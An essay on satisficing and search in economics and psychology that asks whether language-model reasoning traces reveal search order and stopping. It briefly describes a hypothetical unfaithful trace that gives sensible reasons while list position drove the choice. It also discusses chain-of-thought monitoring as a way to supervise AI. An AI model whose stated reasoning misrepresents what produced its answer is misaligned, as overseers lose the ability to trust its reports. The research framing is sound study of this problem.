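# Reading AI reasoning traces as evidence of search order and stopping

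## Satisficing, search order and written reasoning

Satisficing means examining options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough, whereas maximising means comparing all the options and taking the best. Both methods often lead to the same choice, so economists who want to tell satisficers from maximisers have had to record what people do before they choose. Large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a similar record. For example, a model choosing among five suppliers may write a paragraph about the first, another about the second, and then write that the third is good enough. How much this text reveals about the model's search depends partly on what can be inferred about any search from the chooser's behaviour, which economists have studied for decades, and partly on how the text relates to the computation that produces it.

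### Simon's rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that the economic theory of his day assumed far too much about people's ability to choose. It assumed that they could attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, in versions that deal with risk, know the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out these computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed that they often examine alternatives in sequence and take the first satisfactory one. The article does not use the word "satisficing", which Wall (2021) explains is a merger of "satisfying" and "sufficing" in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*.

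In satisficing, the search stops when an option's value reaches a threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level and economists now more often call the reservation level. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are above the threshold. One of his replies is that offers may arrive one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

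In the house sale, the order in which buyers turn up determines the search order (the order in which the chooser examines the options). Chess, Simon's other example, has no such external order. A player who finds a move that forces mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also does. If there are several such moves, the one he plays depends on which he considers first, and Simon admitted that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined".

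The reservation level can also change. Simon suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, and that a chooser who finds nothing good enough may also look for options outside the original set. Later formal versions mostly hold the level constant and add a rule for when nothing qualifies, usually that the chooser goes back to the best option she has seen.

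A fixed reservation level can even be the best policy available. Suppose that looking at one more option costs $k$, that the chooser can always go back to an earlier option, and that she knows how the values are distributed (the density $f$) before she looks. If the best option so far is worth $u$, another look pays only if it has a fair chance of turning up something better. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, derives the level $u^*$ at which one more look exactly pays for itself:

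$$k = \int_{u^*}^{\infty} (u - u^*)\, f(u)\, du$$

The right-hand side is the expected improvement over $u^*$ from one more look. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the equation gives $u^* = 80$ when each look costs 2 and $u^* = 60$ when each look costs 8. The equation doesn't depend on how many options are still unseen, so the same level is right at every step. A chooser who stops at the first option above 80 may therefore be reasoning well. This result assumes that she learns nothing about the distribution as she searches. Simon did a similar calculation for the house seller in his appendix and remarked that it needs almost complete information about future offers. He thought real sellers start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

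### Why final choices cannot identify a satisficer

A woman is choosing among three flats, A, B and C, which are worth 4, 7 and 9 to her. She always views flats in alphabetical order and takes the first one worth at least 6. An observer sees only which flats were on offer (the menu) and which one she took.

| Menu | Satisficer who views A, then B, then C | Maximiser who ranks B above C above A |
|---|---|---|
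| A and B | B | B |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | C | C |
| A, B and C | B | B |

The columns match on every menu. She never takes C when B is available, because she reaches B first and stops. The observer will conclude that she likes B best, although she would be happier in C.

With any fixed search order, a satisficer chooses as if she were maximizing a ranking. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, construct this ranking by placing every good-enough option above all the others and ordering the good-enough options by how early she meets them. If she returns to the best option when none is good enough, the remaining options follow in order of her true preference.

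They also show how much an observer gains by knowing the search order. In their example, a person chooses among a, b and c, which he always sees in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes c whenever he can and otherwise a. On Fridays he takes a whenever he can and otherwise c. Suppose he is a satisficer whose standards vary by the day. On Monday he went past a and b to get to c, so neither was good enough that day, and when c was missing he preferred a to b. His true ranking must then be c, a, b, and on Fridays he lowers his standards enough to accept a. The argument assumes that he satisfices and that the observer knows his search order.

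A second flat-hunter takes A from the menu of A and B, B from the menu of B and C, and C from the menu of A and C. No maximiser with a stable, strict ranking can do this, since A would have to rank above B, B above C, and C above A. A satisficer can, if all three flats are good enough for her and she happens to view A first on the first occasion, B first on the second and C first on the third. When the search order can vary, satisficing can explain any choices, because the observer can always assume that every option is good enough and that the chooser looked first at whatever she took. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, prove this even for data that record how often a person chooses each option from each menu.

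So if the search order is fixed, choice data can't distinguish satisficing from maximising, and if the order is free to vary, any choice data is compatible with satisficing. Caplin, Dean and Martin point out in *Search and Satisficing* that the model has testable implications for choice data only if the search order never changes. A cycle like the second flat-hunter's would refute fixed-order satisficing, but it would refute maximising too.

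Aguiar and his co-authors let the search order vary at random but assume that every option in a menu has some chance of coming first. Anything good enough must then be chosen at least occasionally from every menu that contains it, and anything below the reservation level must never be chosen when something above it is available. For example, if a person picks b half the time from a menu of b and c, then b must be good enough, because a chooser who finds neither good enough always takes the better one. She should then sometimes pick b from a menu of a, b and c as well. If she always picks a there, the model fails.

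This test looks attractive for language models because a researcher can give a model the same menu a thousand times and count its choices, but it has two weaknesses. First, data in which every option is sometimes chosen from every menu pass automatically. A language model in principle gives nearly any answer some small probability, so the result would depend on how rare a choice must be for the researcher to treat it as never made. Second, even with perfect data, as Aguiar and colleagues note, a chooser who considers every option, is indifferent among several top options and breaks the tie at random behaves exactly like their satisficer.

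A researcher can also impose the order by presenting options in a sequence, as buyers do to Simon's house seller. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, build a theory of choice for this setting, including testable conditions for a satisficing procedure. They define a chooser as having stopped at some point in a sequence if her decision would be the same whatever options came afterwards. Testing this requires changing the later options and checking that the choice stays the same, since a single sequence can't show it. With a language model, the researcher usually controls only the order of a list in the question, and the model has the whole list before it writes anything, which makes its situation closer to the chess player's than to the house seller's.

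To observe search more directly, economists turned to two richer kinds of data. Choice process data record how a person's provisional choice (the option she would take if she had to stop at that moment) changes as she thinks. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) develops a formal test of sequential search based on this kind of data. Search data, such as eye tracking or web browsing histories, record which options she looked at and in what order.

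### What a reasoning trace is

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. It can resemble both kinds of data at once. The model mentions options in some order, as in search data, and it may write that option B looks best so far, which reads like a provisional choice. Judging the resemblance requires knowing how the model produces the text.

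A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the user's question and everything the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different traces and different choices. A trace of 600 tokens takes about 600 such rounds, and the final answer is produced in the same way. Once the model has written that B is over budget, that sentence is part of the input to every later step and may well change what the model chooses.

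The words are only the visible part of the process, however. In each round the network represents every token as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms through many layers. The activations computed at earlier tokens remain available for computing later ones. In an ordinary language model, the network and the text so far determine the activations, up to rounding, but a person reading the text cannot recover them from the words. After the network has processed the last word of the question, and before it produces the first word of the trace, the activations may already contain a rough comparison of all the options or a strong leaning towards one of them, which the model does not have to write down.

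The comparison with people is weaker here. A shopper cannot judge a flat by a description she has not yet looked at, so her eye movements limit what she can know at each moment. A model has all the options in its input from the start, so it may have considered option D before mentioning it, even though it writes one token at a time.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what produced the answer, regardless of whether the reasoning is good. Suppose a model picks the last supplier in a list because it tends to favour whichever comes last, while its trace sensibly discusses prices and delivery times. Every sentence about prices may be true, but the trace is still unfaithful because the supplier's position in the list determined the choice. A trace can also be faithful in one respect and unfaithful in another. It might give the options in the order the model weighed them, then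 offer a reason for stopping that had no influence on when the model stopped.

The unwritten part of a model's computation happens in its activations, so researchers try to read and change them directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from activations. To build one for choices, a researcher runs a model on many menus, saves the activations at, say, the end of each question, and trains the classifier to predict from them which option the model finally chose. If the probe does well on menus it has not seen, information about the choice was present before the model wrote anything. A probe alone cannot establish whether the model used that information. To test whether it did, researchers can use steering, which means changing the activations in a chosen direction while the model is running, for instance by adding the average difference between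 activations from runs that ended in B and runs that ended in C. If the choice changes, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, although a large enough push can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with how it normally chooses.

Researchers can also cut a trace off partway and either make the model answer at once or have it continue from that point many times. This gives them evidence closer to the provisional choices that economists study.

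Suppose a model has five options, A to E. Its trace rejects A and B as inadequate, then finds C good enough and chooses it, without mentioning D or E. This looks like Simon's satisficing rule applied step by step. But the same text could come from a model that had compared all five options before it began to write, or from one that favoured C from the start and discussed A and B before choosing it. The trace alone therefore doesn't establish the order in which the model searched or when it stopped. If A, B and C had been the only options, even a perfectly faithful trace would not show whether the model was satisficing, because a maximiser would also have examined all three.

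## How provisional choices and eye movements reveal human search

A record of what a person would have chosen at earlier points in a search can show some of the options she examined and some of their order, which her final choice alone does not show. If someone looking for a flat would have taken A after ten minutes and B after twenty, she must have seen A by the ten-minute mark, and seen B and preferred it by the twenty-minute mark. Economists have worked out what such records can prove, and have paid people to provide them. Other researchers have tracked people's eyes as they choose, or hidden the information so that people must click to uncover it.

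### What a switch reveals

Caplin and Dean study what they call a choice process. For every menu $A$ and time $t$, it gives $C_A(t)$, the chooser's provisional choice from $A$ after she has thought for that long. $C_A(t)$ can include several options if she is indifferent between them. Ordinary choice data include only the final choice from each menu.

In sequential search with recall, the chooser examines options one after another, remembers them, and at each moment favours the best one so far. A choice process fits this description if each option $x$ has a fixed value $u(x)$ and there is a set $S_A(t)$ of options she has examined by time $t$, which can grow but never shrink, such that

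$$C_A(t) = \arg\max_{x \in S_A(t)} u(x)$$

Her provisional choice is always the most valuable option she has examined so far. The definition doesn't specify the order in which she examines the options or when she stops.

If a person finally chooses x from a menu that also contains y, she may prefer x, or she may never have seen y. But if she provisionally chose y and later switched to x, she knew about both when she switched, so she must prefer x. The theorem states that a choice process fits sequential search with recall exactly when the preferences that such switches reveal never form a cycle. (Ties count as evidence too, but a cycle made up only of ties is allowed.) Someone who switches from x to y and back to x violates this condition within a single menu.

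The flat-hunter's final choices ran in a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Satisficing could explain these choices if they were all we had. But suppose her provisional choices show that she settled on the other flat first each time, switching from B to A, from C to B, and from A to C. No search order can explain this, because she had seen both flats every time she switched.

The condition does not test satisficing, since a person who searches sequentially could stop for any reason. For satisficing, the theory adds a reservation level with two requirements. If the menu contains an option at or above the level, the chooser eventually finds one and stops at once. If it contains none, she examines everything. Caplin and Dean point out that neither requirement is testable alone, because a theorist could set the level so that the requirement never applied, above every option for the first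 or below every option for the second.

Together, the two requirements allow an observer to learn something from final choices as well. An option that the chooser held for a while and then gave up must be below her reservation level, or she would have stopped there. If she ends with an option below the level, she must have examined the whole menu, so she prefers that option to everything else in it. An example in Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, shows how this can refute satisficing. In terms of flats:

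- From A and B, the chooser first holds A and then switches to B. She prefers B to A, and A is below her reservation level.
- From A and C, she ends with A. Since A is below the level, she must have looked at C and rejected it.
- From B and C, she ends with C. But C is worse than A, so it is also below the level, and she should have kept looking and found B.

Sequential search alone could explain all three records, because she might never have looked at B in the last menu, but satisficing can't explain them. Under the theory's second theorem, a choice process fits satisficing exactly when the combined preferences from switches and these extra inferences contain no cycle.

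The theory is much less informative about search order. An observer can be sure that the chooser examined every option she provisionally chose. If she never chose an option, she may have examined it and found it worse than her current choice, or she may never have reached it. Her record therefore narrows down the possible search orders if she switched many times, but hardly at all if she never switched.

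### Paying for the choice at a random moment

To test the theory, Caplin and colleagues needed options whose values they knew but participants had to work out, so they used sums of money written in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each sum contained three or seven additions and subtractions, and each menu contained 10, 20 or 40 sums, which made six treatments. The values averaged about $4 and could not exceed $35.

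In an initial, ordinary choice experiment, 22 undergraduates at New York University could take as long as they liked, and only their final selection counted. The students missed the best option in almost 38 per cent of rounds, from 7 per cent with ten short sums to 65 per cent with forty long ones. Presumably nobody prefers less money, so the students must have either overlooked better options or miscalculated.

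The main experiment used the same menus with 76 participants and a different payment rule. Each round began with an option worth $0 selected, and participants had up to two minutes to change their selection as often as they wished. The computer drew a random moment, more often an early one than a late one, and the option selected at that moment became the participant's choice for the round. Participants learned which moment it was only after the round ended. At the end of the session, the experimenters paid each participant for two of the rounds.

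This rule gives participants a reason to state their provisional choices. Suppose a participant has a $6 option selected and finds one worth $9 after twenty seconds, but wants to keep looking until the fiftieth second. If she leaves the $6 option selected and the computer has drawn the thirtieth second, she gets $6. If she selects the $9 option as soon as she finds it, she can still keep looking, and she gets $9. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 participants said they always had their preferred option selected. Others gave less direct answers, for instance that they had rechecked a sum before selecting it.

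Because the experimenters knew what every option was worth, they could reduce the condition for sequential search to a requirement that each new selection be worth at least as much as the last. The experimenters measured how closely participants met this condition by finding the fewest selections they would have to discard for the rest to satisfy it, then reporting the share that remained.

| Sums in the menu | Operations in each sum | Rounds in which participants found the best option | Selections that fit the condition | Estimated reservation level |
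|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 89% | 97% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 77% | 94% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 67% | 95% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 54% | 84% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 49% | 82% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 23% | 86% | $10.84 |

When choosing among forty options written as long sums, participants found the best one in fewer than a quarter of rounds, yet 86 per cent of their selections fitted sequential search. They usually switched to a better option but stopped before finding the best. Of the 76 participants, 68 fitted sequential search more closely than 95 per cent of simulated participants who selected at random. However, the test has limited power in some rounds. Participants averaged 1.4 switches per round after leaving the $0 option, and in a third of rounds they made none, so those rounds could not violate sequential search.

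Caplin and colleagues fitted a model in which participants examined every sum but got some of them wrong, and found that it needed implausibly large errors. With forty short sums, for example, the typical error had to be about $3.50, when the options were worth only $4 on average. Even then, the model predicted too few mistakes in the final choices. With forty long sums, it predicted a 44 per cent failure rate, when the actual rate was 81 per cent. It also predicted more switches to worse options than participants made.

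The experimenters estimated reservation levels from whether, after each selection, participants stopped or chose another option. They assumed that the probability of stopping at an option worth $v$ dollars was $\Phi(v - \bar{v})$, where $\bar{v}$ is the reservation level and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A participant would then stop half the time at exactly the reservation level and 84 per cent of the time at one dollar above it. Participants stopped above the estimated level or continued below it in about 86 per cent of decisions with short sums and 78 per cent with long ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from arbitrary stopping.

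The experimenters counted a participant as having stopped at her last selection only if she then pressed the submit button and was not holding the best option in the menu. Someone who already held the best option might have kept looking without having a reason to switch. Even so, a participant who worked through five more sums, found nothing better and gave up would count as having stopped at her last selection. Provisional choices therefore show when a participant last improved her choice, which may be well before she stopped looking.

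Reservation levels were lower for long sums than for short ones, as optimal search predicts when each look takes more effort. Levels also rose with the size of the menu, and Healy notes in the course slides *ExpEcon Methods* that the theory does not predict this. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may be following a habit from everyday life, where looking at more of a large selection helps them learn what is available. Participants had nothing to learn about the distribution in the experiment, because the instructions included a graph of it.

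Participants whose first selection had a high value stopped quickly, and those who made the most switches took much longer. This is evidence against the possibility that they searched for a fixed time and then took the best option they had found.

Paying for provisional choices may change the search it is meant to record. As a round goes on, it becomes more likely that the random moment has already passed and that further search is wasted. If $\kappa$ is the cost of searching for one period, $q$ the chance that one period is enough to work out an option, and $J(t)$ the chance that search after time $t$ will still affect the payment, then the equation for the optimal reservation level, now written $u_R(t)$, becomes

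$$\int_{u_R(t)}^{\infty} (z - u_R(t))\, dF(z) = \frac{\kappa}{q\,J(t)}$$

where $F$ is the distribution of values. In an ordinary choice $J(t)$ is always 1 and the level stays fixed. Under random-moment payment $J(t)$ falls, so the level should fall too. The participants did not behave this way. A declining level fitted their choices worse than a fixed one, with 32 per cent of the relevant comparisons contradicting it against 24 per cent for the fixed level.

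Their search still differed somewhat from ordinary choice. Estimated reservation levels were lower under random-moment payment in four of the six treatments, and the average failure rate was 43.6 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent in the ordinary version. With a two-minute limit, the ordinary version had a failure rate of 39.5 per cent, so the time limit explains part of the gap and the payment rule probably explains much of the rest.

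In the ordinary experiment, students also clicked on options as they went along, even though only the last click counted. These clicks served as unpaid provisional choices, and they fitted sequential search slightly better than the paid ones. Students switched to a worse option in 8 per cent of rounds, against 10 per cent in the paid version. In this task, at least, people recorded their provisional choices reasonably well without being paid to do so.

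Selections also gave some information about search order. About 53 per cent of participants tended to work down the screen, meaning that their later selections were further down than a random order would produce. These participants were less likely to find the best option when it was far down the list. In a separate experiment with 21 people, each menu mixed sums of one to nine operations, and participants tended to start with the simpler sums as well as those at the top.

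If someone works strictly down a list and selects the tenth option, she has examined the nine above it, so the tenth should be worth at least as much as any of them. Among participants who generally searched from top to bottom, this held in about 92 per cent of cases with short sums but only about 58 per cent with long sums. Even people who move down a list in order seem to skip or skim some of the harder options.

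### Eye movements, clicks and the last option examined

A person who satisfices should choose the last option she examined, unless she examined them all. Researchers can test this if they can see which options she examines. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, compares satisficing with a rival rule in which people decide in advance how many options to examine. Under the rival rule, the best option may appear anywhere in the sequence, and what people find does not affect whether they continue.

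He tested both rules on the browsing records of 152,000 people, looking at which online bookshops they visited in the week before buying a book. Some bought from a shop other than the last one they visited, and the prices they saw did not affect whether they kept searching. Both findings favour the rival rule. He cautions that the data set has little statistical power, and he had to infer many of the prices from other purchases.

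Laboratory studies can follow the search more closely. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, asked 41 hungry students to rate 70 snacks and then choose from pictures of 4, 9 or 16 of them, with three seconds for each choice. An eye tracker recorded where they looked every 20 milliseconds. Participants had to look at a snack while pressing the key to choose it, so they always looked last at the one they chose. It was more informative to check whether they chose the last new snack they looked at or went back to an earlier one.

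The probability that a participant stopped looking at new snacks rose gradually with the rating of the one she was looking at, and never exceeded 50 per cent, even in the first two seconds. A satisficer with a fixed reservation level should almost never stop at a snack rated below that level, unless time is running out, and should always stop at one above it. Averaging over people with different reservation levels would smooth out a sudden jump, but it would hardly explain why people looked at another snack at least half the time when they had just seen one they liked very much. Reutskaja and colleagues found that a hybrid rule fitted better, in which the probability of stopping increases with both the time spent and the value of the best snack so far.

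Thomas et al., in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, removed the time limit and gave 49 people menus of 9 to 36 snacks. Participants pressed the space bar when they had decided and then clicked on their choice, so their last look before deciding did not have to be at the chosen snack. They chose the last snack they had looked at in only 44.6 per cent of trials. The figure was 44.1 per cent in trials where they had not looked at everything, which are the trials where satisficing predicts that they would choose the last snack. They chose the highest-rated snack they had seen 84 per cent of the time. They also increasingly looked back at earlier snacks as a trial went on, which suggests that they were comparing options rather than taking the first good one.

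*A Satisficing Choice Model* (Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe, 2012) used a visual experiment to record both what consumers searched and what they chose. In its model, a product must be acceptable on each feature separately, so a low price cannot make up for poor quality. The data strongly supported a satisficing stopping rule, and the model predicted held-out choices better than a standard model in which consumers weigh up every product. This is good evidence against full maximising. But the standard model does not include search, so beating it does not show that people stop at a sharp threshold rather than becoming gradually more likely to stop.

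Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Participants need several seconds to work out a sum, and they can leave one selected while they work on the next. They can look at a picture of a familiar chocolate bar in about a third of a second and go back to it just as easily. Caplin and Dean expected their model of sequential search to work well for options that people have to understand as a whole, and less well for options that are easy to identify but hard to compare.

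Mouselab, a computer method that psychologists developed before eye tracking became cheap, controls what people can know at each moment. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) describes a screen that shows a table of gambles with the payoffs and probabilities hidden. Clicking on a cell reveals its content, so the clicks show which facts the participant has gathered and in what order. In a later version, people plan a route through a diagram and pay a small fee for each reward they uncover. This fee corresponds to the cost of a look in the theory of optimal search.

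Reutskaja and colleagues summarise earlier Mouselab work by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, which found that people with few options tend to examine one fully before moving to the next, but people with many options tend to compare all of them on one attribute at a time. Suppose someone choosing a laptop checks all the prices, then the battery life of the cheaper ones, and then buys one. She has not examined the laptops one by one, so the satisficing prediction about the last option examined does not apply, but she may still have stopped early.

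Even a complete record of clicks needs interpretation. One group of researchers went through the click records from the planning task by hand and identified 79 strategies. Skirzyński and colleagues automated this work, and their algorithm found four strategies that covered about half of the relevant cases.

### Linking assumptions

Provisional choices and search data are useful evidence partly because researchers record them during the search, so they can check the order of events without relying on what people say afterwards. Unlike verbal reports, neither requires people to describe their thinking. A participant in the sums experiment, for example, selects what she would like to receive and never has to explain why she switched.

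Researchers infer what a person was considering from clicks and eye movements, because they do not observe the search itself. They therefore need a linking assumption, which connects the recorded behavior to the search. Eye-tracking studies assume that looking at an option means considering it. Studies of provisional choices assume that the option a person has selected is the best she has found so far. Reading a language model's reasoning trace as search data requires a similar assumption, for instance that the model considers an option when it writes about it.

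People can consider options without looking at them directly. In the study by Reutskaja and colleagues, the snacks that participants looked at were slightly better than average from the start, which suggests that they could partly see the others in their peripheral vision. A person may therefore have rejected some options that the eye tracker records as unseen, which would lead the researcher to underestimate how much she had searched.

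People can also look at an option without taking it in. Dean notes, for example, that visiting a web page does not mean understanding it. Forgetting is another problem, because the theory assumes that people remember every option they have examined. Reutskaja and colleagues found that when the best snack participants had seen was the last new one they looked at, they chose it 83 per cent of the time, but when they had seen it four snacks earlier, they chose it only 37.6 per cent of the time.

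Looking at an option may even change how much a person values it. Thomas et al. compared models in which looking at a snack only makes it available for choice with models in which it also raises the snack's value while the person is looking. The second type fitted better for 82 to 94 per cent of participants, depending on the size of the menu. If this is right, the order and length of people's looks help determine their choice as well as showing how they reached it. With nine snacks on the screen, participants were also almost 60 per cent more likely to choose the one in the centre, where they were already looking when the pictures appeared, than similar snacks elsewhere.

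The assumption about provisional choices depends on participants having an incentive to keep their selection up to date. Some participants in the sums experiment checked their arithmetic before switching, so they clicked a little after changing their minds. The theory also assumes that each option's value is fixed. That is reasonable for sums of money, but someone choosing a flat may switch from A to B and back to A because she has thought of something new about A. The theory would count this as a violation, even though she compared the flats sensibly.

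Even when the assumption holds, provisional choices don't record options that the person examined and immediately rejected. Eye tracking would often detect such an option, but it can't show whether the person preferred it to the one she already had in mind. Caplin and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods, so that researchers know both what people have looked at and what they would choose at each point.

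## The view that the trace records the search

A reasoning trace appears to supply both kinds of evidence that Caplin and colleagues wanted to combine, since a model usually writes a sentence about supplier B before dismissing it. On the view that the trace records the search, the model searches the options in the order it writes about them and stops searching when it introduces no new ones. Psychologists who ask people to think aloud make a similar assumption about speech and have argued over it for decades.

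### Thinking aloud

By the 1970s many psychologists believed that people's reports about their own thinking could suggest ideas but prove nothing. Herbert Simon, who had proposed satisficing, and the psychologist Anders Ericsson thought this judgement lumped good evidence with bad. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguished the commentary a person gives while she works from the explanation she gives afterwards, and argued that the commentary can be data in the same sense as eye movements or response times.

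They argue that a person solving a problem attends to a small amount of information at any moment, which she holds in short-term memory (roughly what psychologists now call working memory), and that she voices this information when asked to think aloud. If it is already in words, speaking adds almost nothing to the task. If it is a picture, she has to translate it first, which takes time but need not alter what she thinks about. If she is also asked for her reasons, or for details she would not normally notice, she has to think more to produce the report, which can change how she does the task. On this account, people who explain their behaviour afterwards often get it wrong because they never attended to its causes and have to guess.

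Ericsson and Simon did not simply trust the commentary either. A participant could say that she used subgoals to solve a problem without consulting any memory of what she did, so the statement is weak evidence. If she names a particular subgoal that suits the problem and fits the other evidence, it is much harder to explain how she could name it without having used it. The same distinction applies to a model's trace. A model can easily write that it has compared all six suppliers carefully, whether or not it has, but it is harder for it to state correctly that supplier A would cost $5,200 a year without having calculated it.

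In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested the theory with 24 students and four tasks: solving anagrams, choosing between two gambles, completing patterns of shapes, and adding three three-digit numbers in their heads. Each student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two with a report after each problem. The experimenters distinguished two ways a report can mislead. Speaking may change the thinking, so that even an accurate report describes a process that would not otherwise have happened. The report may also leave out thoughts the person had or include thoughts they did not have.

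Thinking aloud lowered accuracy on the additions by 14 percentage points, raised it on the gambles by 20, and had no significant effect on the other two tasks. Ericsson and Simon's theory allowed for the first result, because the additions fill short-term memory with partial sums, but not the second. A typical gambling problem offered a 32 per cent chance of $6.90 or a 54 per cent chance of $4.30, and the students had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff (here the second, by about eleven cents). People can easily say these numbers to themselves, so speaking should only have slowed the students down. Since they chose better when they talked, they were probably choosing in a different way. Of the four tasks, the gambles are the most like choosing a flat or a supplier.

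Russo and colleagues could test properly only for the first kind of error. Checking whether a running commentary is true requires a second record of the same thinking, which they considered nearly impossible to get in enough detail. The reports that students gave after each problem contained substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test the validity of verbal reports empirically instead of relying on a theory to guarantee it.

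Later evidence has been more favourable to thinking aloud. In an experiment reported in *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research*, a computer recorded everything participants looked up. Thinking aloud slowed them down but did not change how much they looked up, in what pattern, or how accurate their judgements were. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. This group solved 49 per cent of the problems, against 53 per cent for a silent group on the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

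But people leave a lot unsaid. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the problem, even though the software prompted participants to speak whenever they fell quiet.

Even incomplete commentary may help identify the process behind a person's choices when the choices alone fit several. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, studied 72 people choosing between gambles. They had a language model write small programs to predict each person's choices, first from earlier choices alone and then from earlier choices plus what the person had said. For 69.4 per cent of people, the best program belonged to a different class when the language model had the commentary. The most common shift was from programs that compare the two gambles directly to programs that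 first work out a value for each. Programs written with the commentary also predicted new choices better on average, although only 59.7 per cent of participants showed this improvement. Some of the changes in class may come from randomness in how the language model writes programs, but we would expect this result if several processes fit the same choices and speech helps to tell them apart.

### Why a model's text may be a better record

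The worry that speaking changes thinking mostly does not apply to language models. Psychologists usually want to know how people choose in silence, so any effect of speaking distorts their results. But people use reasoning models with the writing included, so researchers usually want to know how a model chooses while it writes, and the writing is part of the process they are studying.

Each sentence a model writes becomes input to its later steps. The sentence may not matter to the model's choice, since the network can also draw on its activations. But a person's words need not have even this much connection with what she does next. A shopper, for example, may mutter that flat B seems fine and give it no further thought.

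In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and many co-authors asked whether people could supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning, and argued that on hard tasks the connection between the written reasoning and the model's computation has to be close. Today's language models are mostly transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, each building on the results of the layers below it. For every new token the network starts again at the first layer. Each layer can look back at earlier tokens, but it sees only what the layers below it produced there. A result that emerges in the top layers at one token therefore cannot reach the bottom layers at the next unless the model writes something down. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, some of its intermediate results have to pass through the text, which then plays roughly the role that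 working memory plays in Ericsson and Simon's theory.

How strongly this argument supports reading a trace as a search depends on the choice the model faces. If the options are the long sums from the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, a model probably has to write out at least some of the arithmetic, and the text will show which sums it has worked on. If the question gives each option a score out of 100, the network can compare the scores in a few layers and doesn't need to write about any of them. Between these extremes, a researcher can test how much a model needs the text by making it answer without any and measuring how many fewer good answers it gives. The argument also covers only what the model must write. A model may write much more than it needs to, and Korbak and his co-authors warned that changes in how companies train and build models could weaken the connection between a model's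 text and its reasoning.

The clearest case of a written search comes from a model trained to produce one. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They generated 500,000 searches with twelve conventional search procedures and wrote each one out as text, including the dead ends and the returns to earlier positions. Only about 57 per cent of these searches reached the target. A small language model trained on them solved 51 per cent of new problems, while an identical model trained only on the correct solutions solved 26 per cent. A problem counted as solved only if a correct solution appeared somewhere in the text, so the model had to carry out its search there.

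Because the model wrote out its searches, Gandhi and colleagues could list the positions it visited on each problem and measure their overlap with the positions that each of the conventional procedures visited. The largest overlap was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model had not simply copied one procedure from its training data.

Even here, the text leaves out part of the search by design. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the current position, the choice of where to go next, returns to earlier positions and checks for whether the target had been reached. They left out estimates of how promising each position was and decisions to abandon unpromising branches, because they wanted the model to develop its own versions of these. A reader can therefore see where the model went but not why. If the model dismissed a branch without writing about it, the trace doesn't show that it considered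 the branch, just as an eye tracker misses a snack that a shopper rejects from the corner of her eye.

Stopping is also easy to interpret in Countdown. A position either hits the target or does not, and the search can end at the first success, just as Simon's chess player can stop after finding a forced mate. A model choosing a supplier has no such check, so a researcher has to infer what the model counted as good enough.

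In 2024, a written search for a game with five starting numbers could run to 60,000 tokens, while the model of Gandhi and colleagues could take in only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) reports that they generated shorter searches to fit, which performed less well. Models now accept much longer texts, but training a model to write less may still hide parts of the search from people reading its traces.

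Most language models learn to write largely from finished explanations, which leave out the wrong turns that Gandhi and colleagues put back. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the remarks that ten chemistry students made while solving problems and asked it to produce the next remark as a novice would. Where a student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote out a solution to the whole problem. Its remarks also followed much more smoothly from the preceding ones than the students' did. The model was imitating students, so these remarks are not a record of its own reasoning. They are still a reason to be careful with a trace that moves neatly from one option to the next, because the neatness may come from habits of writing.

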